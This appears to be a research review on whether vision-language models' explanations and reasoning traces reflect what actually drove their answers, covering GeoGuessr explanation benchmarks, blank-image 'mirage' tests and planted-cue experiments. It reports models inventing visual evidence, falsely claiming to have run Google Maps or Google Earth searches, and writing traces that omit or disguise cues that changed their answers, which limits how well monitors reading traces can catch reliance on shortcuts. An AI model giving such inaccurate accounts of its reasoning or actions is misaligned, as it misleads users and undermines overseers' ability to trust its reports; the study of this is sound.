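*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with those of Casapu, Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, three expert GeoGuessr players who are also co-authors of the paper. Diao and Santanam rank in the top 0.01% of players. The experts produced 800 explanations for 500 Google Street View scenes from popular GeoGuessr maps. All three explained the same 150 scenes, and they divided the other 350 among themselves.

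The researchers asked the experts to follow their actual thought process. A typical statement describes a feature and where in the world it occurs, for example that short roadside posts with a vertical reflector and a black cap are found in Austria and the former Yugoslavia. The researchers preferred such descriptions to "this is an Austria bollard" because a non-expert can check them against the picture. The experts also had to say how much a clue narrowed the location. They cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture.

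GeoRC prompted the models to act as a professional GeoGuessr player, guess the country and city, and explain the evidence in detail, with one point per line. It therefore grades the explanations in the visible reply, not the hidden reasoning that GPT-5 and the Gemini models produced before replying.

A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scores each explanation. Let $C$ be the model's explanation, with statements $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and $E$ the expert's, with statements $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The judge gives each statement a score $s$ from 0 to 100 for how well the other explanation supports it. Then

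$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(c_i, E), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(e_j, C), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is high when the expert also cited the model's evidence, and recall, $R$, is high when the model cited the expert's evidence. Agreeing on the country raises neither score unless the model and the expert cite the same kind of evidence.

The judge never sees the picture, so an invented road sign lowers a model's score as much as a real one that the expert didn't mention. The researchers also tried a judge that checked each statement against the picture, but its correlation with the experts' grading was 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the text-only judge. This is unsurprising, because the experts were grading overlap between explanations. $F_1$ measures how far a model and an expert agree on the relevant evidence, and only indirectly whether the model's description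 is true.

### How the models scored

The experts' row in the table compares the experts with one another. One baseline is an explanation written by a language model that was given the city and country but not the picture. The other is an expert's explanation of a different, randomly chosen scene.

| Source of the explanation | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Correct country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
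| Human experts | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0 to 97.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4 |
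| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4 |
| Baseline: place name, no picture | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |
| Baseline: random scene | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – |

The best models score about 13 points below the experts, although Gemini 2.5 Pro names the right country more often than one of the experts. GPT-4.1 has the highest $F_1$ of any model but the lowest country accuracy of the five commercial ones. Its lead in $F_1$ is within the margin of error, but its deficit in accuracy is not small. A model's ability to locate a photograph seems only loosely related to its ability to explain the location.

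Gemini 3 Pro falls short of the experts mainly on recall. Its precision is close to the experts' 55, but comparing the experts in the opposite order swaps their precision and recall, which puts Gemini's precision 13 points below theirs. Its recall is far below the experts' in either order. An expert often cites the same evidence as Gemini, but Gemini leaves out much of what the expert used.

Some of the gap may come from GeoGuessr itself. The experts occasionally used the game's compass, which the models didn't have, and also cited clues such as the Street View car and the quality of its camera. Players who have learned the same tricks tend to agree with one another.

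Talreja and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models "catastrophically fail", because they do only slightly better than a baseline that was given no picture. The comparison is a little harsh, since the baseline was given the correct location, while these models got the country wrong about a third of the time. The models were also small, because the researchers lacked the hardware to run larger ones.

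The newest models in the table date from 2025. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models*, report an $F_1$ of 60.3 on GeoRC for a system that gives a newer Qwen model rules drawn from expert players. That would beat the human average, but their scores don't seem comparable with the original ones, because they give 48.9 to GeoCLIP, an older system that matches pictures to coordinates and writes no explanations.

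### What goes wrong in the explanations

Talreja and colleagues also read low-scoring explanations and sorted the errors by type. Because they selected explanations with low scores, their examples show which types of errors occur but not how common they are.

In **geographic misattribution**, the model notices a feature that is in the photograph but associates it too strongly with one place. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed a white roadside post with an orange reflector, called it the standard German design and chose Germany, but the road was in Czechia. An expert would typically list every country with such posts and use other clues to choose among them.

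A **hallucination** is a feature the model describes that isn't in the picture. Shown farmland in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a factory in the distance as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt. Newer models still hallucinate. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tests models that can move around in Street View, includes a landmark hallucinated by GPT-5.2 among its examples of failure.

Some explanations include **false claims of tool use**. Qwen3-VL placed an Australian scene in New Zealand and wrote that it had examined Google Earth, although none of the models had access to tools. A reader can detect this kind of error from a record of the model's actions, without seeing the picture.

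Other statements are true but **irrelevant**. Llama 3.2 supported its guess of Victoria, Australia, by noting that the sky was blue with white clouds and the road was well maintained. Both statements would pass a check of perception steps, but they apply to much of the world.

Finally, models **miss small details**. They overlooked yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge in Panama, distant snow poles in Norway, and the black back of a faraway road sign in Brazil. Talreja and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder loses such details. To test this, they shrank pictures from 2,880 by 1,546 pixels to 256 by 256 and gave both versions to Gemma 3. When one picture was shrunk, the model's guess changed from Vermont to the Cotswolds in England, and its explanation no longer mentioned a stop sign that people could still see. This shows that resolution affects Gemma 3's answers, but not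 that the encoder loses small details at full resolution.

In another pair of pictures from this test, Gemma 3 guessed North Dakota from the large version and Kharkiv, in Ukraine, from the small one. It cited overhead power lines as evidence both times. The power lines were really there, but they can hardly explain why it chose one place over the other.

### Right country, invented evidence

A model can locate a photograph correctly and still give a false explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a photograph of a rural bus stop as taken in Ukraine. In its explanation, it cited faint Cyrillic letters on the shelter as part of the name of a nearby city, Zolotonosha, and claimed that a Google Maps search had confirmed the location. The picture contained no such letters, and the model had not run a search. A user who checked only the country would have missed both errors.

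This could happen in at least three ways. The model may have recognized the general look of rural Ukraine without relying on anything it could put into words. It may have settled on Ukraine first and then written down what a Ukrainian bus stop would probably have. Or it may have used something real on the shelter, such as a painted pattern, and misdescribed it as letters.

James Hays, who co-wrote GeoRC, combines the first two explanations. He told Georgia Tech that the models recognize the place implicitly and then start "hunting for evidence to support that", because the features they invent so often fit the correct guess. This is a good argument against the idea that the inventions produced the guesses. An invented sign carries no information about where the camera was, so guesses based on invented signs should usually be wrong. Something real in the picture must have pointed to Ukraine.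 It could have been the overall look of the scene or a detail of the bus stop that the model misdescribed, and Hays's argument is consistent with either.

Talreja and colleagues observe that the models' explanations often state the conclusion first and then justify it. A model such as Llama 3.2 has no hidden reasoning, so evidence it writes after the guess can't have helped produce the guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could have considered the evidence in hidden reasoning before replying, so the order of their visible replies is weak evidence of how they reached their guesses. In any case, Gemini's explanation of the Czech road put the conclusion last.

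GeoRC's baseline without a picture scores about 18, which is what the commercial models should score if they merely recognized a place and recited what such places usually contain. They score 40 or more, so on average their explanations draw substantially on the picture, though any single sentence could still be invented.

The experts' explanations may not fully record their thinking either. Casapu said that writing down his reasons helped him see why he was making his guesses, which suggests he didn't always know. His explanations are better evidence of which clues are in the scene than of how he reached his answer.

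In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that mention the right clues also give better answers. They collected videos in which people work out a location step by step, and volunteers verified 861 visible clues for 310 pictures. A judge model then checked which clues each trace used, and the trace's score gave more weight to clues that should narrow the location more. The correlation between this score and the quality of the answer was positive but weak, ranging from 0.12 to 0.39 across models. It was lowest for GPT-5, whose reasoning was available only in summary.

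Qian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. On a separate set of questions about countries, going from medium to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's o3 by only 1.3 points and made GPT-5 slightly worse. On questions about streets, going from low to medium effort produced relative gains averaging 14% on pictures from Chinese videos and 6% on pictures from YouTube. These results fit the idea that models mostly recognize countries but have to reason to identify streets. They are only suggestive, because the models reasoned to some extent at every level.

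A more direct test would be to blur the surface of the bus shelter and ask again. If Gemini still chose Ukraine and still reported Cyrillic letters, the letters would look like a justification. If it no longer chose Ukraine, something on the shelter probably influenced the original answer, even though the explanation misdescribed it.

In one example from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model placed a photograph of a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio, and its explanation relied mainly on the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci storefronts. When the researchers removed the Tiffany storefront, the answer stayed the same and the explanation shifted to other clues. When they instead added a plaque with José Martí's name, both the answer and the explanation moved to Coral Gables, Florida. The plaque clearly affected the answer. It is less clear whether the storefront did, because the model may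 have used it without needing it.

Researchers can also find the important objects without asking for an explanation. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) does this for image classifiers by deleting or inserting parts of a picture and measuring the effect on the prediction. In a test with three countries, the parts its method selected were more informative than random regions of similar size. A similar test on a VLM could show whether the objects in the model's explanation are the ones that affect its answer.

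### A fixed sequence of questions

If a model's free-text explanation doesn't mention which side of the road cars drive on, readers can't tell whether the model missed this clue or treated it as unimportant. In *GeoChain*, Yerramilli, Pande and colleagues (2025) remove this ambiguity by asking every model the same 21 questions about each picture. The first four are about boats, vehicles, traffic lights and flags. Later questions cover the hemisphere, continent, driving side, country, coast, climate and size of the town, and the last four cover the language, state, city and coordinates.

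The full collection has 1.46 million street-level pictures from Mapillary, a crowdsourced photo service, and the researchers tested eight models on 2,088 of them. The correct answers about objects came from a program that labels the regions of a picture. Many of the other answers came from facts the researchers recorded about each of the 24 cities in the collection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 82% of all answers correct. On the questions about visible objects, seven of the eight models scored between 91% and 93%. The share of coordinates within 50 kilometers of the true location varied much more, from 28% for Pixtral Large to 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at identifying objects but got only 51% of the coordinates right. Yerramilli and colleagues see this as a disconnect between noticing clues and using them to find the location. However, boats and flags are seldom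 important clues. None of the 21 questions is about the poles, bollards or soil that GeoRC's experts used, so a model could do well on the questions about visible objects and still miss the useful evidence. The near-tie on those questions may also reflect mistakes in the automatic labels, which would limit every model's score.

The fixed sequence of questions makes it easy to compare models and see where each one fails. Accuracy drops at the question about the country, recovers on easier ones about deserts and hills, and falls again at the end. A reader could also look for contradictions, such as a model answering "Japan" but saying people drive on the right.

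But the models may not have reasoned in the order of the questions. They received all the questions together and returned an answer and brief reasoning for each, and the researchers scored only the answers. A model that recognized Amsterdam at once could work backward from the city to the country, climate, language and driving side, and its answers would still appear to progress from general to specific. The researchers acknowledge that some of the images may have been in the models' training data, which would make immediate recognition more likely.

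When the answer key uses city-wide facts, a model that identifies the city has an advantage over one that accurately describes the street in the photograph. For example, a quiet suburban street may look like a small town, but the answer key describes the whole city.

Yerramilli and colleagues also trained an older model, Qwen-VL, on 900 examples from five cities and tested it on five others. Its share of correct answers rose from 47% to 68%, and its average error fell from 5,867 to 2,963 kilometers. They conclude that it learned to connect visual evidence with locations. That may be partly true, but it still placed only 6% of the pictures within 25 kilometers, and some of the improvement could come from learning which answers are usually right.

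A model required to go through the evidence may still not base its answer on it. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five VLMs street photographs with a true but imprecise hint from the user, such as "I took this photo near X." When the picture was hard to read, the models' answers were typically as far from the true location as the hint was, which suggests they were mostly repeating it. A structured checklist of evidence did not help, even when the picture was clear.

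## Blank pictures and planted cues

Comparing a trace with the scene can't show whether the model used the picture, so researchers change what the model receives. In some experiments they remove the picture, so any visual detail in the trace must come from somewhere else. In others they keep the picture and add a cue that has no bearing on the right answer, such as a hint from the user. If the cue changes the answer, they know one cause of that answer and can check whether the trace mentions it.

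### Gray pictures

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that writing a trace usually lowered accuracy slightly. They also ran two tests in which they replaced every picture with a plain gray one of the same dimensions. These tests covered Qwen2.5-VL-7B and eight reasoning models that other groups had built by training it further.

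In the first test, the questions and options stayed the same. Random guessing would answer 38.8% of the questions correctly on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.6% when it answered directly, and seven of the eight reasoning models scored between 41% and 44.5%. Kancheti and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can find some answers from the wording of the question and general knowledge.

The effect is small, and some of it may only reflect how often each model guessed, because the scoring rules count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. On the OmniSpatial benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15% and the reasoning model GThinker scored 38%. A score as low as 15% suggests that Qwen2.5-VL-7B often declined to answer, which is sensible when the image is a blank gray rectangle.

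In the second test, Kancheti and colleagues added the option "Cannot determine from the image" to each question and counted it as the only right answer. They also ran this test on two other model families.

| Model | Chose "cannot determine" when answering directly (%) | Chose it after writing a trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 43.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.5 | 32.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1 | 50.6 |

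Asking for a trace made all three models less likely to abstain. The eight reasoning models, which wrote traces throughout this test, abstained even less in most cases. Their abstention rates ranged from 5.6% for GThinker to 47.7% for VL-Rethinker.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the most informative of the three models in the table. LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL3 scored only 38% and 43% with the real pictures, barely different from guessing, so their behavior may not carry over to models that can use a picture. The averages also combine very different results from individual benchmarks. When InternVL3 answered directly, it abstained on 99% of the two-dimensional questions in CV-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of photographs, but on only 5.5% of the three-dimensional ones.

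One likely reason for the drop is that the model starts describing a scene and then chooses an answer with that description in its context. Training may also contribute. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and if every training problem has one, the model never receives a reward for declining to answer.

The scoring could exaggerate the problem for some models. Under the published instructions, the judge should treat a reply of "Cannot determine" as no answer unless it includes an option letter. But ViGoRL, one of the reasoning models, is prompted to give the text of the option instead of its letter. If the judge applied the letter requirement in the second test, it would have marked some of ViGoRL's correct abstentions as wrong.

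### The cave and the trees

A CV-Bench question is about where a cave is in relation to some trees. In the second test, the options were "above", "below" and "Cannot determine from the image". ViGoRL, a model trained specifically for spatial reasoning, received a gray picture. It wrote that the cave entrance appeared to be at the bottom of the image, with the trees higher up, and gave the point (300, 450). It then wrote that the entrance was "clearly situated at the bottom of the image", gave a second point, (250, 550), and answered "below".

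The wording of the question is enough to explain this trace. The question mentions a cave and trees, implying that both are in the picture, and the options allow only two relations. Caves usually open at ground level and trees rise above the ground, so a language prior favors "below". The trace gives the objects' positions as the reason for the relation, but the model had no positions to observe. It must have invented them to fit the relation, or drawn both from the same prior.

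The coordinates make the trace look like a record of measurements, but both points lie on the same uniform gray. They come partly from the prompt, which tells ViGoRL to include specific coordinates in its reasoning steps and to select the most relevant option if the answer is unclear. The prompt can't explain the whole pattern, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention rate still fell by 33 points with a prompt that only asked the model to write out its thinking before answering.

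If the original photograph shows a cave below some trees, ViGoRL could write the same sentences about it, and a judge that checked each perception step against the photograph would find them true. Visual faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a written relation came from the picture, especially when those objects are usually arranged that way.

But the gray picture doesn't show that ViGoRL ignores real photographs either. The model may rely on what is typical only when the picture shows nothing. A photograph of a cave high in a cliff, above the treetops, would be a better test, because the language prior and the picture would then support different answers.

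### Pictures that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that each refer to a picture and sent them to commercial models without any picture. They call a confident answer about the missing picture a mirage. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

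Some replies were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people in a crowd and reported a bright area on the left side of a brain scan. When asked to identify a celestial object, it described the polar ice cap of Mars, while GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the craters of the Moon. Such disagreement could help expose an invented picture. It would be less useful for the cave and the trees, because models with the same language prior would tend to invent the same arrangement.

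The 60% figure includes bare guesses as well as invented descriptions, because a judge model counted every reply as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues saw fewer mirages in the companies' consumer apps than through the programming interfaces, although adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back.

A study at Carnegie Mellon University found a much lower rate. According to CMU, researcher Vohra analyzed nearly 11,700 responses from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions with no image attached. The models declined to answer about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Both studies suggest that models invent content often enough to matter, but neither gives a rate that would hold for other prompts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

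Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks without their pictures or videos. Four commercial models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio makes the models look less dependent on the pictures than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with the pictures and about 48% without them, keeping 63% of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell by more than half, from 51 points to about 23.

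GPT-5.1's score fell further when its instructions said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess, with worse results in 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had a picture uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. This is plausible, but the instruction to guess also changed the prompt in other ways, such as asking for a reason.

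The same study reports no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in traces written with and without a picture. This is the researchers' impression from reading the traces, and they don't describe a blind comparison. They also showed that such text needs no vision by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The model outscored the commercial models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

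*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from textual clues without representing any picture. In the other, it internally represents a picture that isn't there and answers as though it had seen it. ViGoRL might have inferred "below" from the words and then written a scene to match, or it might have represented a cave under trees and described that. The trace would look the same in both cases. The paper presents the distinction as a hypothesis and leaves a causal test to future work.

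A milder test hides part of the picture. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, accuracy fell only marginally when the researchers covered up to 75% of the relevant visual evidence. They infer that models often rely on the question and its format instead. That may be right, but accuracy would also barely fall if the visible part contained enough information to answer.

### Planting a cue in a depth question

Models seldom have the picture removed in normal use. A planted cue changes the input much less and gives the researcher something specific to look for in the trace. Balasubramanian and colleagues planted cues in 100 depth questions from CV-Bench. Each question asks which of two objects, marked by colored boxes in the picture, is closer to the camera, as in the mug and kettle example. The researchers used three cues in the text and three similar ones in the picture.

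| Type of cue | In the text | In the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint written over the picture |
| Mark | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | The order of the two options | Which object is on the left |

None of these changes which object is closer. For every question, the researchers made one version in which the cue favored the right answer and one in which it favored the wrong answer. Let $n$ be the number of questions. Let $a$ be the number that the model got right with the helpful cue and wrong with the misleading one, and $b$ the number for which the reverse happened. The accuracy gap is the difference between the model's accuracy on the two versions:

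$$\text{accuracy gap} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{helpful}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{misleading}} = \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

To rule out chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 20 and $b$ is 5, the gap is 15 percentage points and $\chi^2$ is 9. A value that large would occur about three times in a thousand if the cue had no effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyzed traces only for cues that passed this test at the usual 5% threshold.

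The main comparison of models measures articulation on the $a$ questions, where the answer followed the cue. GPT-4.1 gave each trace one of three labels. "Relied" means that the trace gives the cue as at least part of the reason for the answer. "Discarded" means that the trace mentions the cue but implies that the answer would have been the same without it. "Unmentioned" means that the cue doesn't appear. When the experiment shows that the cue changed the answer, a "discarded" trace is in one respect worse than an "unmentioned" one, because it implies that the cue made no difference.

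### Which cues appear in the traces

The study covered 12 models from 2024 and 2025. Six were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and the researchers class two others, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, as models trained on written examples of reasoning. Models in both groups effectively never mentioned these cues, however large the accuracy gap. Training on written reasoning apparently did not make models more likely to mention them.

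The other four were QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which the researchers class as trained with reinforcement learning. These models mentioned the cues much more often and had smaller accuracy gaps. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, but they differ from the rest in other ways. Three of the four are commercial products whose size and training data are not public.

Such models can still be misled even when their gaps are smaller. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* that misleading captions substantially reduced the robustness and confidence of VLMs trained with reinforcement learning.

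The four models also mentioned hints more often than marks, and cues in the text more often than similar cues in the picture. They rarely mentioned the thickness of a box or which object was on the left, even though these cues affected their answers. This is the most worrying result for someone reading traces on spatial questions, because a preference for the object on the left is the kind of shortcut they would want to find.

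Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when it would seem like a reasonable basis for an answer. People give reasons like "the user said it was A," but not "its box has a thicker outline." Another possibility is that the model doesn't register the thicker outline as a distinct feature, even though the outline affects its internal activity enough to change the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

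The researchers also tried showing the models 25 solved examples before each question. In some runs, the cue pointed to the right answer in every example. Examples with this pattern increased the accuracy gaps of the models trained with reinforcement learning, but those models didn't mention the cues more often. Gaps were often large without such examples too, so models can rely on irrelevant features even without an artificial setup.

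### Traces that argue for one answer and give another

In some traces, the model reasons correctly and then switches to the wrong answer. In one, it wrote that a refrigerator "appears smaller and more distant compared to the door", then concluded that the refrigerator was closer and chose it, without mentioning the cue. In another, it argued that a desk could hardly be closer to the camera than the pillow on it, then wrote that it had been told to follow the hint and chose the desk.

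Balasubramanian and colleagues call such traces inconsistent. The trace in the second example includes the reason the answer changed. The first gives no explanation, but a reader can tell from it that something other than the stated evidence determined the answer. In Uppaal and colleagues' diagram, the answer seems to have come by the path that bypasses the trace.

Inconsistent traces were more common when the cue favored the wrong answer. The comparison itself explains part of this difference, because when the cue favors the right answer, a model that reasons correctly already agrees with the cue and has no need to switch. GPT-4.1 also had instructions to flag any sudden reversal, and even a mismatch between an answer and its option letter, so some of these traces are ordinary mistakes.

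The researchers suggest using inconsistency as a warning sign when a trace doesn't mention a cue. This would have helped least with cues in the picture, because inconsistent traces were less frequent there. Readers need the most help with those cues, since the models also mentioned them less. A model biased toward the object on the left can usually produce a smooth argument for that object, such as that it looks larger, and such a trace contains no contradiction.

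### Birds and their backgrounds

Researchers added the cues described so far. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a collection of pictures in which the misleading cue is part of the scene. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a land bird. Some pictures show the bird in a matching environment, and others show a mismatch, for example a waterbird on land. In the mismatched pictures, the bird's shape and plumage point to one answer and the background to the other.

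The table shows eight of the 12 models. The last column gives the share of traces that included the background as a reason for the answer.

| Model | Type of training | Accuracy with matching background (%) | Accuracy with mismatched background (%) | Traces citing the background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 | Reasoning examples | 93 | 29 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Instruction tuning | 93 | 34 | 67 |
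| LLaVA-CoT | Reasoning examples | 95 | 36 | 94 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Instruction tuning | 97 | 49 | 41 |
| QVQ-72B | Reinforcement learning | 96 | 62 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction tuning | 98 | 75 | 88 |
| o4-mini | Reinforcement learning | 96 | 85 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reinforcement learning | 97 | 90 | 70 |

Three of these models correctly identified only a third of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. So the background often influenced their answers more than the bird did. The larger and more recent models did better, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by seven points.

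On the bird task, instruction-tuned models cited the background in 41% to 88% of their traces, though the same models almost never mentioned a planted cue in the depth questions. How often models mention a cue evidently depends on the cue at least as much as on the training. Unlike a thick outline in a depth question, habitat is also real evidence about a bird. A birdwatcher would use it too, but should give it little weight when webbed feet are clearly visible.

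These rates are not quite comparable with those for planted cues. The matched and mismatched pictures are different photographs, not two versions of one, so they don't show which individual answers the background changed. A trace that describes a picture will often mention the water anyway, and GPT-4.1 judged only from the text whether the trace relied on it. A model could cite the lake as evidence for a duck it had already recognized. Placing the same bird on both backgrounds would show which answers depended on the background, and researchers could then check whether those were the answers whose traces cited it.

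Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a similar test with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the model had to classify each person as blond or not. The collection has more blond women than blond men. The model mentioned gender in many traces but gave it as a reason in almost none. The researchers contrast this with Waterbirds and again suggest that models cite only factors that seem reasonable. However, the accuracy gaps on CelebA were at most ten points. If gender affected only a small fraction of the answers, most of the traces that didn't cite it were accurate in that respect.

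### What silence about a cue proves

When a paired test shows that a cue changed an answer, a trace that doesn't mention the cue leaves out one of the answer's causes. A reader who relied on that trace would misunderstand what produced the answer.

Even so, it holds better for a group of traces than for any single one. In the example with $a = 20$ and $b = 5$, five answers moved against the cue, presumably for unrelated reasons such as random variation in the model's output or a slightly different reading of the question. If unrelated changes are equally common in both directions, about five of the 20 answers that moved with the cue would have changed anyway, so there would have been no influence to disclose in about a quarter of those traces.

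A trace's failure to mention a hint also doesn't prove that the reasons it gives are false or had no effect, since the hint can influence the answer by changing those reasons. Zaman and Srivastava, who measured such indirect effects, argue that such a trace may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that influenced an answer.

They tested this idea by generating many traces for each question and keeping those whose answer followed the hint. If $n$ such traces exist and $c$ of them mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

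$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this probability reached almost 0.9 for the small model Gemma 3 4B when $k$ was 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. Drawing more traces made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or took the form of black squares beside the answers. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions of the professor's hint resulted from selection, while omissions of the other two hints may have deeper causes.

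The high figure for Gemma offers limited reassurance because even a low rate of mention per trace could produce it. If every trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. A user normally reads one trace, which at that rate would usually not mention the hint. The result does show that the model can mention the hint, which is useful to anyone who can sample many traces.

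A trace that doesn't mention a cue doesn't show that the model meant to hide it. Without the paired test, the omission also gives no information about whether the cue mattered.

### Readers who don't know what to look for

Researchers who plant a cue know what to search for in a reasoning trace, an advantage ordinary readers lack. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*. They used mathematics problems contained entirely in a picture and added a misleading hint as text, so the hint was the only text that could affect the choice of answer. They compared how often each model chose the hinted answer with and without the hint, over ten attempts per problem. Most kinds of hint clearly made the models choose that answer more often.

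A second model then evaluated the traces. In one version of the task, its instructions mentioned a possible hint, and it judged whether the hint influenced the reasoning. In the other, its instructions didn't mention hints, and it judged whether the first model relied mainly on text or on the picture.

The first task was easier for two reasoning models, Qwen3-VL-Thinking 8B and 32B. Their traces often referred to the hint, but worked it into a long, coherent argument that looked like an analysis of the picture. For two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models, whose traces were shorter and seldom mentioned the hint but visibly conflicted with the picture, the second task was easier. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that fluent reasoning can disguise reliance on text. The second question is a little crude, since a model may rely mostly on the picture and use the hint only to make its final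 choice.

They also wrote the hints into the picture, and most had about the same influence and were about as easy to detect as before. This suggests that written cues are fairly easy to detect wherever they appear, and that outlines and positions are harder. The result doesn't fully agree with the earlier study, in which models mentioned even written hints less often when the hints were in the picture.

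### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested whether a model that mentions a cue is better at resisting it. Their cues were marks in the picture and hints in the text that pointed to a wrong answer. Some questions were about the colors of polygons. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly without any cue.

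In 50 polygon scenes, misleading marks alone led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the answer they pointed to 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the researchers added a misleading text hint, the model chose that answer 49 times, but all but six explanations mentioned at least one of the cues.

Most of the explanations that mentioned a cue mentioned only the text hint. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the hint, three only the marks, and five both. Checking only whether the trace mentioned a cue would count all 43 as successes, although 35 of them left out the marks. The newer Qwen3.5-9B had its own set of 48 polygon scenes, which it had answered correctly without cues. It mentioned at least one cue in all 48, but followed the cues in 24 and resisted them in the other 24, so a mention did not indicate whether it had followed them.

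Asking models to be more open didn't reliably help either. When prompted to describe the visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned a cue in 39 of 40 matched polygon scenes, up from 33, but it gave the wrong answer endorsed by the cue in all 39, as many as before. Across 12 combinations of model and task, such errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

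Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran small tests on newer commercial models, with both kinds of cue present. Besides the polygons, they used photographs with recolored objects and questions about artistic style or visual similarity.

| Model | Task | Followed the misleading cues | Of these, mentioned neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recolored photographs | 0 of 48 | – |
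| GPT-6 Luna | Style and similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recolored photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Style and similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

The samples are too small, and the test conditions too varied, to rank the models. The results do show that planted cues still work on models from 2026, and that their effect depends heavily on the task. GPT-6 Luna ignored the cues in every recolored photograph but followed them in most questions about style and similarity, where none of its 19 explanations mentioned them. Style and similarity are less clear-cut than an object's color, and a model may rely more on a cue when the picture doesn't settle the answer. Many questions about depth are similarly uncertain, but none of these three tasks tests depth or position.

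## Answers given with and without a written trace

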